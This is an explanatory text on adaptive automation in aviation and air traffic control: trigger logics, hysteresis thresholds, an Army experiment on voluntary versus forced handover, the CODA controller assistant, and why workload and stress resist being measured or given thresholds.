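A trigger determines when the machine responds, but not how much it does. In a 1985 report for the US Navy, Barnes and Grossman described three logics for responding to a critical event. The levels in the table come from Inagaki and refer to Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

| Logic | What the machine does | What it leaves to the person | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
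| Emergency | Carries out the whole response | Nothing | 7 or higher |
| Executive | Prepares the response and stops before the final step | The decision to go ahead | 5 |
| Automated display | Handles all the display findings that are not critical | The most important tasks | 7 or higher |

If a missile comes within a critical distance, emergency logic starts the defence at once. Executive logic gets the defence ready and waits for the pilot. Aegis uses executive logic in the mode where an operator has to press the fire button, and emergency logic in its fully automatic mode.

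Inagaki puts display logic at level 7 or higher, though it sounds like the mildest of the three, because the computer judges which work is minor enough to clear away, usually without involving the operator. As with the filter that delays an airliner's fire bell, people can't object to a decision they don't know about. A rule could reduce this problem by naming the displays the computer may handle, instead of letting it handle whatever is "non-critical".

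### Why one threshold is not enough

Suppose a computer takes over steering whenever a pilot's workload score is above 70 and hands it back whenever the score is below 70. If the score wavers between 69 and 71, control will switch at almost every reading.

Smoothing the readings would reduce this problem, but the steering could still change hands repeatedly because each handover changes the pilot's score. Say the score is 75 and the steering accounts for 20 points of it. The computer takes over the steering, so the score falls to 55. Since 55 is below 70, the computer hands the steering back, the score returns to 75, and the computer takes over again. With a reading every five seconds, the steering would change hands twelve times a minute, even though the pilot's situation hadn't changed and every reading was accurate.

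The usual remedy is to have separate thresholds for switching on and off, which engineers call hysteresis. A household thermostat works this way. To prevent the loop, the thresholds must be far enough apart:

on threshold − off threshold ≥ drop in the score when the automation takes over

In this example, the takeover and handback thresholds must be at least 20 points apart, plus a margin for random fluctuation. Ignoring that margin, the computer could take over when the score rises above 70 and hand back when it falls below 50. After the takeover the score is 55, so the computer keeps steering. It hands the steering back only once the score from the pilot's other tasks falls below 50, so the 20 points added by steering leave the total below 70.

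A minimum holding time gives further protection. If the system must wait 60 seconds after each automatic change before making another, it can't switch control back and forth rapidly, however erratic the readings are. But a pilot whose workload jumps just after a handback may have to wait a minute for help, so the rule should exempt emergencies. It should also never make a person wait to override the machine.

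Some designs also require a condition to last for a set time before the machine responds. This confirmation time filters out brief spikes, but unlike a holding time, it doesn't guarantee how long the new arrangement will last.

The right holding time is unclear. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control at fixed intervals of 15, 30 or 60 seconds. According to Inagaki, they found that excessively short cycles disrupted performance. He also reviews an experiment that found both benefits and drawbacks from short cycles, and one by Glenn and colleagues (1994) that found faster reactions in a tactical task and no harm to flight-management tasks.

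The 1995 experiment used a timer, so the changes came whether or not people needed help. It supports having a minimum time, but it doesn't show that 60 seconds is safe for a different task or for a trigger that responds to workload.

Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that the disruption occurs because people coordinate simultaneous tasks with a learned routine, which rapid switching may not leave them enough time to assemble. They add that the routine may also take time to retrieve after a very long period of automation. If so, designers may need to set a maximum length for each automated period as well as a minimum. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) also warn that rapid changes can leave operators unsure who is responsible for what.

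### Who should start the help

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) calls automation "adaptable" if the operator changes its level and "adaptive" if the system does. O'Hara and Higgins use "adaptive" for both and describe the trade-off between them. Asking for help adds work, possibly when the operator is already too busy, and operators won't ask if the effort outweighs the benefit. Unrequested help avoids that effort but can distract or disorient the operator.

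The early experiments support both sides. Hilburn and colleagues (1993, also reviewed by Inagaki) compared executive logic with emergency logic and found a slight disadvantage when the computer started the automation itself. That agrees with the 1991 result from Hancock's group, described earlier, which favoured letting people choose. The experiments by Harris's group favour letting the computer start the automation, because people's choices worked less well after abrupt changes in workload, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on.

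The result on tiredness suggests that if a procedure tells operators to switch on the automation when they are tired, those who most need to follow it may be the least likely to do so. This adds to Rouse's worry that overloaded people can't spare the attention to manage an aid. But these results don't show that the machine should take over without asking. Under executive logic, the computer detects the need and the person only has to answer, which may be easier for someone who is tired, though they might not answer sensibly.

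### The US Army's experiment with 24 aviators

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues in the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory's 2026 series, describes a more recent experiment on who should make the change and how much the machine should explain. Twenty-four qualified Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 hours of flying experience, did four desktop tasks at once: responding to warning lights, retuning a radio, keeping a drifting circle on a target and managing fuel levels.

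A workload model triggered the automation, because the researchers considered it not yet feasible to turn noisy physiological signals into usable instructions. They calculated workload scores for 192 combinations of the tasks. During each session, the program displayed the score for the previous ten seconds and projected it five seconds ahead. When the score rose above an upper threshold, the program picked the task whose automation would help most. When it fell below a lower threshold, the program picked a task to return to manual control. The program could project the score because the scenario file listed the coming events, information that a real aircraft does not have.

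Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of display (transparent or opaque) and handover (voluntary or forced). The transparent display showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and let the aviator adjust some of the program's decisions. The opaque display had only the automation switches. With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the program made the change, and the aviator could neither refuse nor reverse it. The automation was deliberately imperfect, with target scores of 80% on three tasks and 85% on tracking.

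The table gives some of the averages. In their analysis, the researchers reversed the signs of the radio and multitasking scores so that higher numbers meant more workload. In the table, these scores have their original signs, so higher is better.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviators' own workload rating (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
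| Workload score from the model | 22.9 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 26.0 |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection of what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Averaged over the two displays, comprehension was higher with voluntary handover than with forced handover (about 0.84 compared with 0.64), and so was the radio score (69 compared with 44). Some of the gain in comprehension may come from the test itself, because it included a question about which tasks had been automated, and people who had made those changes themselves presumably remembered them more easily. Forced handover did slightly better on perception of the displays' current state, at 0.64 compared with 0.56.

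The researchers also concluded that voluntary handover increased trust, based mainly on aviators spending less time watching tasks the automation was doing. That decrease was statistically significant for only one task, fuel management, and trust questionnaires showed no significant difference. Less watching is also not clearly a good sign when the automation is designed to score only about 80%.

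Forced handover kept the model's workload score steady. The standard deviation between aviators was under 2 points, compared with more than 8 when they could choose. But the aviators' own workload ratings did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

The findings on transparency are harder to accept because two of them conflict with the paper's own table of averages. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload, made multitasking less efficient and weakened projection, and they recommend opaque displays with voluntary handover as the default. But in the table, multitasking efficiency and projection were better with the transparent display, while comprehension was somewhat better with the opaque one. Unless the table is wrong, the experiment isn't good evidence for hiding the automation's reasoning from pilots.

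The case for voluntary handover is stronger, but forced handover in this experiment was unusually strict. The aviators couldn't veto a handover or take a task back, so the results don't show how they would have responded to a machine that took over a task first but let them reverse the change. The researchers would still allow forced takeovers in emergencies such as an imminent collision, with a clear justification and a quick way to regain control.

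### CODA, an assistant for air traffic controllers

CODA, a European research project, has written rules that change who starts the help as demand rises. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe its design. CODA is a digital assistant for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. It has three modes:

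| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Recommends taking over a task | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking over a task and allows a short time for a veto | CODA takes the task |

The modes apply only to routine support work, such as changing the code that identifies an aircraft on radar. Keeping aircraft apart is always the controller's job. The limit depends on an action's purpose as well as its type, so CODA may suggest a speed change to smooth the traffic flow, but not to keep two aircraft apart. It must not take over any task for a flight in a suspected conflict.

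CODA chooses its mode from three indices: the complexity of the traffic, the amount of routine work, and the controller's mental state. Each index is low, medium or high, which count as 1, 2 and 3, with one value for the present and another for the near future. A high mental-state value means that the controller has little capacity left. The score for each index is a weighted average:

score = present weight × present level + future weight × predicted level

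The weights add up to 1, and the highest of the three scores determines the mode. For example, if traffic is medium now but CODA predicts it will become high, equal weights give a score of 2.5, which CODA uses if the other two scores are lower. Taking the highest score prevents low scores from offsetting a high one, as they could in an average.

CODA can move up a mode only after the score has stayed at or above an upper threshold for a set time, and down only after it has stayed at or below a lower threshold, normally for at least as long. Moving up to Proactive-Strong, the strongest mode, also requires a sufficiently reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. The estimate doesn't have to show strain, so heavy traffic could put CODA in that mode even when the controller is coping well.

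Veyrié and colleagues leave the weights, thresholds and times as symbols, so an inspector couldn't test the rules until somebody chose the values. The choice needs some care because the score moves in steps. With equal weights, it can only be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3. If the upper threshold were 2.2 and the lower one 2.1, a score alternating between 2 and 2.5 would cross both, and having two thresholds would achieve nothing. A lower threshold of 1.7 would solve this, because a score of 2 would then fall between the two thresholds and leave the mode unchanged.

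The rules for a missing mental-state estimate have a similar problem. According to the explanation of the design, CODA can stay in Proactive-Light without the estimate, using traffic and routine work alone. But under the list of mode changes, CODA switches from Proactive-Light to Manual if the estimate becomes unavailable or unreliable, and another rule then returns it to Proactive-Light if traffic is still heavy. The minimum reliability is also a single threshold with no set time, so an estimate that hovered around it could make CODA switch back and forth, which the other thresholds are meant to prevent.

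The designers also checked the logic in simpler ways. Three indices, each at one of three levels now and in the near future, make 3⁶ = 729 combinations, too many for a controller to learn. A decision tree at most four steps deep groups them into short if-then rules for increasing, decreasing or keeping the level of automation. CODA can show the rule it used as an explanation, such as that traffic is about to become heavy. The team also collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about what CODA should do in particular situations. The team treats these judgements as material for adjusting the rules, not as proof that controllers would accept them.

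## Why "high workload" has no agreed threshold

The thresholds in CODA are symbols, with no numbers assigned. Anyone choosing numbers for them would look for a published level at which people become overloaded. Researchers have looked for one since at least the 1980s, but they have not agreed on the level or on what it would measure.

### Demand, effort and spare capacity

Definitions of mental workload mostly refer to the demand of the task, the effort a person spends on it, or the capacity they have left. *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature*, a NATO report, quotes several that don't match. Eggemeier and colleagues (1991) defined workload as the portion of a person's capacity that the task requires. Gopher and Donchin (1986) defined it as the difference between the capacity required and the capacity available. Hart and Staveland (1988), cited in *What do subjective workload scales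 really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019), defined it as the cost to the operator of reaching a particular level of performance.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Three pilots fly the same approach, which demands 60 units of capacity.

| Pilot | Capacity | Task demand | Effort spent | Capacity unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Tired | 70 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
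| Tired, and no longer answering the radio | 70 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

A rule that offers help when demand exceeds 50 would help all three pilots, including the rested one. A rule based on effort would miss the pilot who has stopped answering the radio, because that pilot is working less. A rule based on unused capacity would help only the tired pilot who is still doing the whole job. Gopher and Donchin's definition works best here because it compares capacity with what the task requires, which leaves a margin of 40 for the rested pilot and 10 for each of the others. But a machine applying that definition would need a measure of each pilot's capacity, and no instrument provides one.

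The definitions also differ in whether they allow for a redline at all. Defining workload as a ratio of demand to capacity gives overload a natural starting point, where demand exceeds capacity, but defining it as a cost sets no obvious upper limit. Matthews and colleagues point out that "cost" and "resources" also lack definitions, and that some researchers think a person's resources expand and shrink with the task. Fuller argued in 2005 that workload just means difficulty.

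### Four ways to measure it

The most popular questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). As *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* explains, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the overall score is a weighted average of the six. Many researchers use a simple average instead. Both scores mix demand, effort and performance, which workload researchers usually insist are different from workload.

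People normally fill in the questionnaire after the task, so they summarise many minutes from memory, and a few bad moments can have an outsized effect on their ratings. The ratings may also reflect the situation more than the person's exertion. In a driving-simulator study by Melman and colleagues (2018), people rated their effort lower when the lanes were wider, even though they drove much faster.

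A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. A researcher might ask a driver to press a button at every beep, and slower presses suggest that driving leaves less spare capacity. But the presses may also slow down on curves because the driver's hands are busy. An artificial task is also a nuisance in real operations. Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues, in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, therefore built theirs into the job. Fifteen people docked a simulated spacecraft and, when they had time, pressed a button to answer a light. The longer the light stayed on, the less capacity they presumably had to spare. Measures of this kind accurately estimated people's questionnaire answers only when the researchers added information about the task or the person's background.

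Operators and their employers care most about performance on the main task, but it is a useful measure of workload only over part of the range of task difficulty. People can do an easy task equally well with very different amounts of effort, and they may all fail at a very hard one. An operator can also keep performance steady for a while by trying harder, so the score may stay normal until the operator is close to the limit.

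Physiological measures include the brain's electrical activity (recorded by electroencephalography, or EEG), heart rhythm, pupil size, sweating and nose temperature. They provide continuous readings without interrupting anyone, which makes them appealing for the workload triggers described earlier. But they also respond to many things other than mental workload. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* describes a case in which people's heart rates rose because they were squatting. Physical effort can also hide a real change in mental workload. Pupils respond to light, and resting heart rates depend on fitness, so researchers usually compare a person's readings with a baseline taken at rest.

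*Human Mental Workload*, a survey of definitions and measures, lists the criteria researchers use to test workload measures. Two matter especially for a trigger. Sensitivity means the measure responds when the work becomes harder or easier, and diagnosticity means it also identifies the source of the change. If a controller's heart rate rises whenever the work gets harder, whatever the cause, it is sensitive but not diagnostic, and a computer relying on it could take over the wrong task. Inagaki argues that adaptive automation needs a measure with both properties.

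### How weakly the measures agree

If measures of workload all measure one quantity, they should rise and fall together. *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 150 people who monitored a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle, watching for threats, changes in the scene, or both at once. The researchers recorded brain activity, heart activity, blood flow to the brain, oxygen in the frontal cortex and eye movements, and collected workload ratings.

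Several measures responded reliably to differences between scenarios, but not all to the same ones. How long people fixed their eyes on one point and an EEG-based index both distinguished doing one task from doing two. Other measures distinguished threat detection from change detection but were less effective at distinguishing one task from two.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why measurements vary together. They found no general workload factor. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber, 2014), an earlier conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reported that each factor belonged to a single response system. So a person whose heart showed strain would not necessarily show it in the eyes or the brain. Both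 papers advise caution in judging an individual operator's workload.

The 2019 paper by Matthews and colleagues discusses this problem across four simulation studies, in settings that included nuclear plant control and unmanned vehicles. Harder work always raised people's ratings of their workload and changed at least one physiological measure, but the pattern of changes differed between settings. Researchers commonly treat a steadier heartbeat (less variation in the time between beats) as a sign of high workload, yet harder tasks made the heartbeat steadier in some cases and less steady in others. A trigger calibrated in one setting could therefore withdraw help in another just as the work became harder.

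Workload ratings also predict performance poorly. The same paper collects correlations between NASA-TLX scores and performance on demanding tasks, and the table shows some of them. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect linear fall in performance as rated workload rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. For the "own performance" item, people rated how well they thought they had done, with higher numbers meaning worse.

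| Task | People | Correlation of performance with overall workload | Correlation of performance with "own performance" rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for a visual signal, 36 minutes | 187 | −0.12 | −0.37 |
| Watching for a signal that requires thought, 36 minutes | 101 | −0.31 | −0.45 |
| Arithmetic under time pressure | 112 | −0.35 | −0.42 |
| Unmanned vehicle, detecting changes | 150 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
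| Unmanned vehicle, detecting threats | 150 | −0.02 | −0.12 |

Overall workload had the expected relationship with performance in only four of the ten comparisons. The strongest correlation was −0.35, so workload scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in performance. In a driving simulator with 173 people, the scores had practically no relationship with how steadily people steered or how quickly they reacted. People were better at judging whether they had done badly, which is useful, but asking about performance doesn't measure workload.

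Better measurement might close some of the gap, since sensors pick up movement, people interpret the questionnaires differently, and few researchers correct for people who rate even trivial tasks as demanding. Matthews and colleagues doubt that fixing all this would make the measures interchangeable, because a feeling of strain, a bodily reaction and a choice about where to direct attention are different things. They note that the measures may agree better when researchers follow changes within one person instead of comparing people. That comparison is more relevant to a trigger, but studies of it don't yet support a general scale either.

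### Attempts to draw a redline

Textbook diagrams often show performance as an upside-down U, with people doing badly when they have too little to do, better with a moderate amount, and badly again with too much. A workload redline would mark the point on the right-hand side where performance becomes unacceptable. Mitchell and Samms, in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling*, looked at more than a decade of attempts to find that point and reported no consensus. For SWAT, a workload questionnaire, researchers had proposed redlines between 40 and 50.

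Mitchell and Samms worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, where modellers estimate crew workload before a vehicle is built. Their software, IMPRINT, simulates each crew member's tasks, scores the demand of each task on seven scales, such as vision, hearing, speech and fine movement, and combines the scores for simultaneous tasks. Earlier Army projects had each compared the result with a single threshold, either 60, 40 or 7. The modellers found all three hard to defend to the engineers they wanted to persuade.

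In one example, a tank driver's workload might peak at 200 and the loader's at 60. A threshold of 40 counts both as overloaded, but it directs nearly all the attention to the driver. The driver's score also falls to 31 when the tank is standing still, and the average of the driver's two scores, 115.5, doesn't describe the workload in either condition.

They therefore gave up the single number and divided a mission into segments, such as moving towards the enemy and engaging a target. They then ran a model of the existing tank and used each crew member's highest and average workload scores in each segment as that person's thresholds. If a redesigned tank kept everyone at or below those thresholds, they recommended it for further testing.

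This is a sensible way to compare designs, but the threshold only reflects the workload the old tank imposed. If the old tank overloaded its loader, the new one could do so too and still pass. Using the method also requires knowing in advance which segment the crew is in, and an adaptive system would have to detect that during the battle.

*Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction*, a study of helicopter pilots by Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues (2025), set the threshold in two other ways. The pilots rated their workload aloud from 0 to 100 during an easy flight and a difficult one. A rating counted as high if it was above the 75th percentile of that pilot's ratings on the easy flight. Up to a quarter of the ratings on the easy flight therefore count as high, however easy the flight was. For the NASA-TLX, the study used a cut-off of 47.78,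 the median of 152 published results for piloting tasks. A median would divide those results in half even if none of the pilots had been near overload.

The simple average behind that score can also hide high demands. A pilot might rate mental demand at 90, time pressure at 85 and effort at 70, but physical demand at 5, frustration at 15 and performance at 15 (a low rating means the pilot thinks the flight went well). The average is 46.7, so this pilot's workload counts as low.

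A defensible redline would need much more evidence. Drawing on the professional standards for psychological tests, Matthews and colleagues list five requirements:

- The questions suit the particular job.
- The answers aren't distorted, for example by a wish to look capable.
- The items behave statistically as if they measure one thing.
- The scores predict performance and objective signs of strained capacity.
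- Using the redline leads to visible improvements in safety or performance.

Workload measures have best met the last requirement, because designers have used them to improve aircraft. The second and third are harder to meet, partly because few researchers have studied them. The second would become harder still if ratings controlled the automation, because a pilot who dislikes losing the controls could learn to report a workload of 40.

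### Peak, average, total and time above a limit

Even a perfect workload meter wouldn't determine which operating rule is better, because its readings change from minute to minute and somebody has to decide how to reduce them to one number. The nuclear-plant simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001), described earlier, shows how the choice of measure can change which rule looks better. One step in the emergency procedure is to shut off the flow in a particular pipe. A person or a machine must send the command, move the valve and check that it has closed.

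The researchers divided these tasks between the operator and the computer according to levels 5, 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They ran the procedure many times with random variation, under different assumptions about how reliable the operator and the automation were. The software used Wickens's theory to estimate workload from moment to moment. Level 6, which gives the operator a window to veto the computer's action, was fastest, while level 7, in which the computer acts first, required the least mental work.

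So the designer first has to decide whether to save time or mental work. Inagaki then lists four ways to express workload over a whole procedure: its peak, its average, its total over time, and the length of time it spends above a threshold. He reports a single winner for workload, not a separate one for each measure. They need not agree. In this invented example, three rules handle the same emergency:

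- With a consent rule, the job takes ten minutes, at a steady workload of 60.
- With a veto window, it takes four minutes, at a steady 75.
- With a computer that acts first, it takes ten minutes. The operator's workload is 30 for nine of them, but jumps to 95 for one minute while the operator works out what the computer has done.

| Measure | Consent rule | Veto window | Acts first | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
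| Completion time (minutes) | 10 | 4 | 10 | Veto window |
| Peak workload | 60 | 75 | 95 | Consent rule |
| Average workload | 60 | 75 | 36.5 | Acts first |
| Total workload (score × minutes) | 600 | 300 | 365 | Veto window |
| Minutes above 70 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Consent rule |
| Minutes above 50 | 10 | 4 | 1 | Acts first |

Each rule is the best on two of the six lines. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 moves the consent rule from best to worst, although the operator's work is unchanged. A requirement to "minimise operator workload" would let a manufacturer choose whichever line suited its product.

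The right measure of workload depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. If one overloaded minute could make an operator miss a fatal alarm, the peak matters most. If the worry is exhaustion by the end of a shift, the total is probably better. The average is risky for emergencies because quiet minutes lower it without making the overloaded minute any easier.

### Are these constructs folk models?

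Some researchers think that the search for a redline fails because workload isn't a scientific quantity in the first place. Sidney Dekker, a researcher on safety and human error, made this kind of argument with David Woods in 2002 and with Erik Hollnagel two years later. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, compare such constructs to folk psychology, the everyday explanations people give for each other's behaviour. Their main example is complacency, the idea that automation makes people stop paying attention. They make three charges against folk models:

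- They replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into things that researchers can measure.
- Nobody can prove them false.
- People apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

Suppose a pilot misses a radio call and an investigator blames high workload, but the only evidence of high workload is the missed call. The explanation can't be shown to be wrong, and it adds nothing to the observation. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend focusing less on uncertain states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance.

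Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the constructs of workload, situation awareness and trust in automation. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure these constructs through behaviour, physiology and ratings, supported by computer models. They also argued that the constructs are distinct from performance and that claims about them are falsifiable. The dispute was partly personal, since the critics had called the trio's own framework of types and levels of automation "abracadabra".

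The reply is convincing on falsifiability. Wickens's theory predicts that a second visual task will interfere with reading a display more than a spoken task will, and an experiment could show the opposite. The theory also divides capacity into kinds, which partly answers the charge of relabelling. But having many measures is a strength only if they agree, and the 2015 experiment with 150 people found no general factor behind them. The charge of overgeneralising also still holds against any redline taken from one job and applied to another.

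De Winter, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, takes a middle position. In his view, a NASA-TLX score means only that people filled in a form in a certain way and a researcher processed the answers, but it can still be useful if it predicts something. A quality-of-life questionnaire might combine health, friendships and job satisfaction, which don't form one underlying quantity, and still help predict suicide. Dekker has called this attitude an "ethical cop-out". For a rule-writer, it is a workable compromise as long as the rule names the questionnaire, the task and the outcome that the score predicts, but it doesn't justify using the same number elsewhere.

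The dispute has since widened. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating people as machine components whose variability designers should remove. They argue that systems work because people vary what they do to make up for gaps in the design. In one of their examples, operating theatre staff had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before every procedure to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so routinely that they came to call the result the "normal" screen.

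Their argument suggests that workload triggers could activate at the wrong time. An experienced controller under pressure might shorten radio calls and postpone minor jobs. A computer programmed around the usual way of working could classify this as failing performance and take over from somebody who is coping well. Inagaki, who favours adaptive automation far more, points out that operators handle multiple tasks differently. Some have spare capacity when others are at their peak, so an algorithm built for the average operator would suit neither group.

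### Comparing designs and reading one person

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to handle once it is clear why workload is being measured. A designer comparing two cockpits needs to know which one demands more from pilots on average. An adaptive system has to detect whether a particular pilot is overloaded now, so evidence that is good enough for the designer may be almost useless for this purpose.

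Suppose a new display raises the average workload rating by 8 points, and ratings of any one display vary between people with a standard deviation of 20. If 100 people try each display, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so the experiment will usually detect the change. But if only one person tries each display and ratings follow a bell curve, the new display will get the higher rating only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

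Researchers can also tolerate delay. Archer, Lewis and Lockett (1996) used the same software as Furukawa's group to study whether a destroyer's bridge crew could shrink from nine people to three. They could compare several ways of dividing the work, and nobody's safety depended on getting an answer within seconds. The table lists the main differences.

| | Comparing designs | Triggering automation |
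|---|---|---|
| Whose workload | The average of a group | One person's |
| When the answer must arrive | After the trial | Within seconds |
| Task | Chosen by the researcher | Whatever happens, including the unexpected |
| Effect of random error | Shrinks as more people take part | Can cause a wrong takeover or a missed one |
| Diagnosticity | Helpful | Necessary for choosing which task to take over |

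A trigger could reduce the effect of differences between people by comparing each pilot's readings with that pilot's own past readings, but this is only a partial solution. *A survey of machine learning for estimating workload* (Bhagat Smith and Adams, 2026) notes that estimates can also differ for the same person doing the same task on different days.

### The best detectors so far

Machine learning has made progress on estimating one person's workload. The 2025 helicopter study is among the more realistic tests, because it used professional pilots in a full-motion simulator. In the difficult flight, they had to pick up a medical crew, land on a ship's deck, make an emergency landing in bad weather and cope with an engine failure. Nine pilots took part, but faulty sensors spoiled the data from two. A model used 76 features of the pilots' bodies, the helicopter and the controls to estimate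 whether each pilot would rate the workload as high or low.

The model had a ROC AUC of 0.836, which means it would score a randomly chosen high-workload moment above a randomly chosen low-workload one about 84% of the time. Roques and colleagues were surprised to find that data from the helicopter and its controls predicted workload better than the physiological data did. The model relied most often on features that captured how much the pilot was using the controls.

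That makes the sensors cheaper and less intrusive, but limits what the model can detect. Its accuracy seemed to fall during tasks that don't show up in the flight data. For example, a pilot who is thinking hard about a fuel problem may barely move the stick. Results also varied considerably between pilots. The researchers asked two instructors to predict the workload at key moments, and the model did worse when trained on these predictions than on the pilots' own ratings. The instructors apparently could not predict precisely how hard the pilots would find each moment, which is a problem for triggers that rely on a table of expected task demands.

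Models based on brain activity face other problems. *A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System*, published in January 2026, reports average accuracy above 70% in telling low from high workload during mental arithmetic and finger tapping. That is well above chance, but the tasks are much simpler than flying. Brain recordings also contain stable personal traits, which a model can rely on instead of signs of workload. The method in *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) is designed around this problem, and its developers tested it on people whose data the model had never seen, including air traffic controllers. *FOCUS* (2026), another EEG paper, also names differences between people, tasks and settings as an obstacle.

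A model can also score well without detecting workload, as *Machine learning performance in EEG-based mental workload classification across task types*, a 2025 systematic review, explains. If the hard version of an experiment adds a listening task, the model may learn to recognise listening instead of workload. In one widely used dataset, each person had a single task session with a single workload rating, so a model trained and tested on the same people could recognise the person and return that person's rating.

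In their August 2026 survey of the wider field, Bhagat Smith and Adams count a method as sensitive if it has at least 80% accuracy or a comparably small numerical error. A number of methods meet this standard, some of them across different tasks. Among the methods that do so across tasks, those that reach 80% accuracy only choose between two levels of workload, but a few others estimate a numerical score with a small error. Very few methods are diagnostic, meaning able to tell visual overload from, say, overload of speech or hearing. The survey found no widely accepted method for tasks that the model has never seen, and an emergency is quite likely to be such a task.

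### Why most alarms could be false

An accuracy of 80% or 85% sounds good enough for a trigger, but its value depends on how often overload happens. In statistics, a detector's sensitivity is the share of real overloads that it catches, a narrower meaning than the one workload researchers use. Its specificity is the share of normal minutes in which it correctly stays silent. The share of alarms that are correct is:

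correct alarms = (overload rate × sensitivity) ÷ (overload rate × sensitivity + (1 − overload rate) × (1 − specificity))

Suppose a pilot is overloaded in 5% of minutes, and the detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%. An eight-hour shift would then include 24 overloaded minutes, of which the detector would catch about 20 and miss about four. It would also raise about 68 false alarms in the 456 normal minutes, so only about 23% of its alarms would be correct.

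| Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 11% |
| 85% | 85% | 23% |
| 99% | 85% | 26% |
| 85% | 99% | 82% |

Catching nearly every overload barely improves the result, while raising the specificity improves it far more, because most false alarms come from the long stretches of normal work. Accuracy alone is misleading, since a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 95% of minutes and would easily meet an 80% accuracy target.

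Requiring several alarms in a row would remove random errors, but it wouldn't help a pilot whose naturally fast heartbeat looks like overload all day. The harm from the remaining false alarms depends on what the machine does in response. Sixty-eight offers to hide a map layer would be irritating, but 68 unnecessary takeovers of the steering could be dangerous.

Laboratory tests can hide the problem, because researchers often use equal amounts of easy and hard work. With overload in half of all minutes, the same 85% detector would be right in 85% of its alarms. To get the figure for a real cockpit, a designer has to know how often overload occurs there, which depends on the threshold for "high" workload. If "high" means the top quarter of a pilot's ratings, as it did for the easy helicopter flight, the overload rate is 25% by definition and about 65% of the alarms are correct. Moving the threshold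 changes that percentage without changing the detector or the pilot's actual workload.

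## Why "stress" is harder still to write into a rule

Workload is tied to a task, but stress can come from a task, a divorce or a hot cockpit. People also use the word "stress" for the effects of these things on the body or mind. A rule that mentions stress therefore needs to define it before anyone can choose a sensor to measure it.

### Demand, bodily response or appraisal

Researchers use the word in three main ways:

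- Stress as a demand from outside, such as noise, danger or a deadline.
- Stress as a response of the body. In the 1930s the endocrinologist Hans Selye noticed that rats reacted to cold, injury and poisons with many of the same changes, including enlarged adrenal glands and stomach ulcers. He came to define stress as the body's non-specific response to any demand.
- Stress as an appraisal. The psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman argued in 1984 that stress arises when people judge that a situation strains or exceeds their resources and threatens their well-being.

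Suppose a trainee and a veteran fly into the same thunderstorm. Both face the same demand, but perhaps only the trainee feels unable to cope. If the trainee has taken a beta blocker, which slows the heart, a heart monitor may not show the trainee's stress.

A single study can use all three meanings. *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning* (Uendes, Antonides and colleagues, 2026) analysed heart recordings from 127 people. It introduces mental stress as demands that exceed a person's resources, then defines it as a physiological response to challenging tasks. But it labels the recordings by task, so every half-minute of a reasoning test counts as stress, even for someone who enjoyed it. On average, people's hearts sped up and their moods worsened during the tasks, but some people's hearts slowed down.

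### Feggetter's checklist

Accident investigators faced the same ambiguity. Feggetter's 1982 checklist of human factors to consider after an aircraft accident has three headings for stress. Gawron reproduces the checklist and describes it as still in use.

| Heading | Part of the checklist | What the investigator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Life stress | Social system | Events such as a relative's death, divorce or marriage |
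| Physical stress | Situational system | Physical condition, nutrition, drugs, smoking, alcohol, fatigue, lost sleep |
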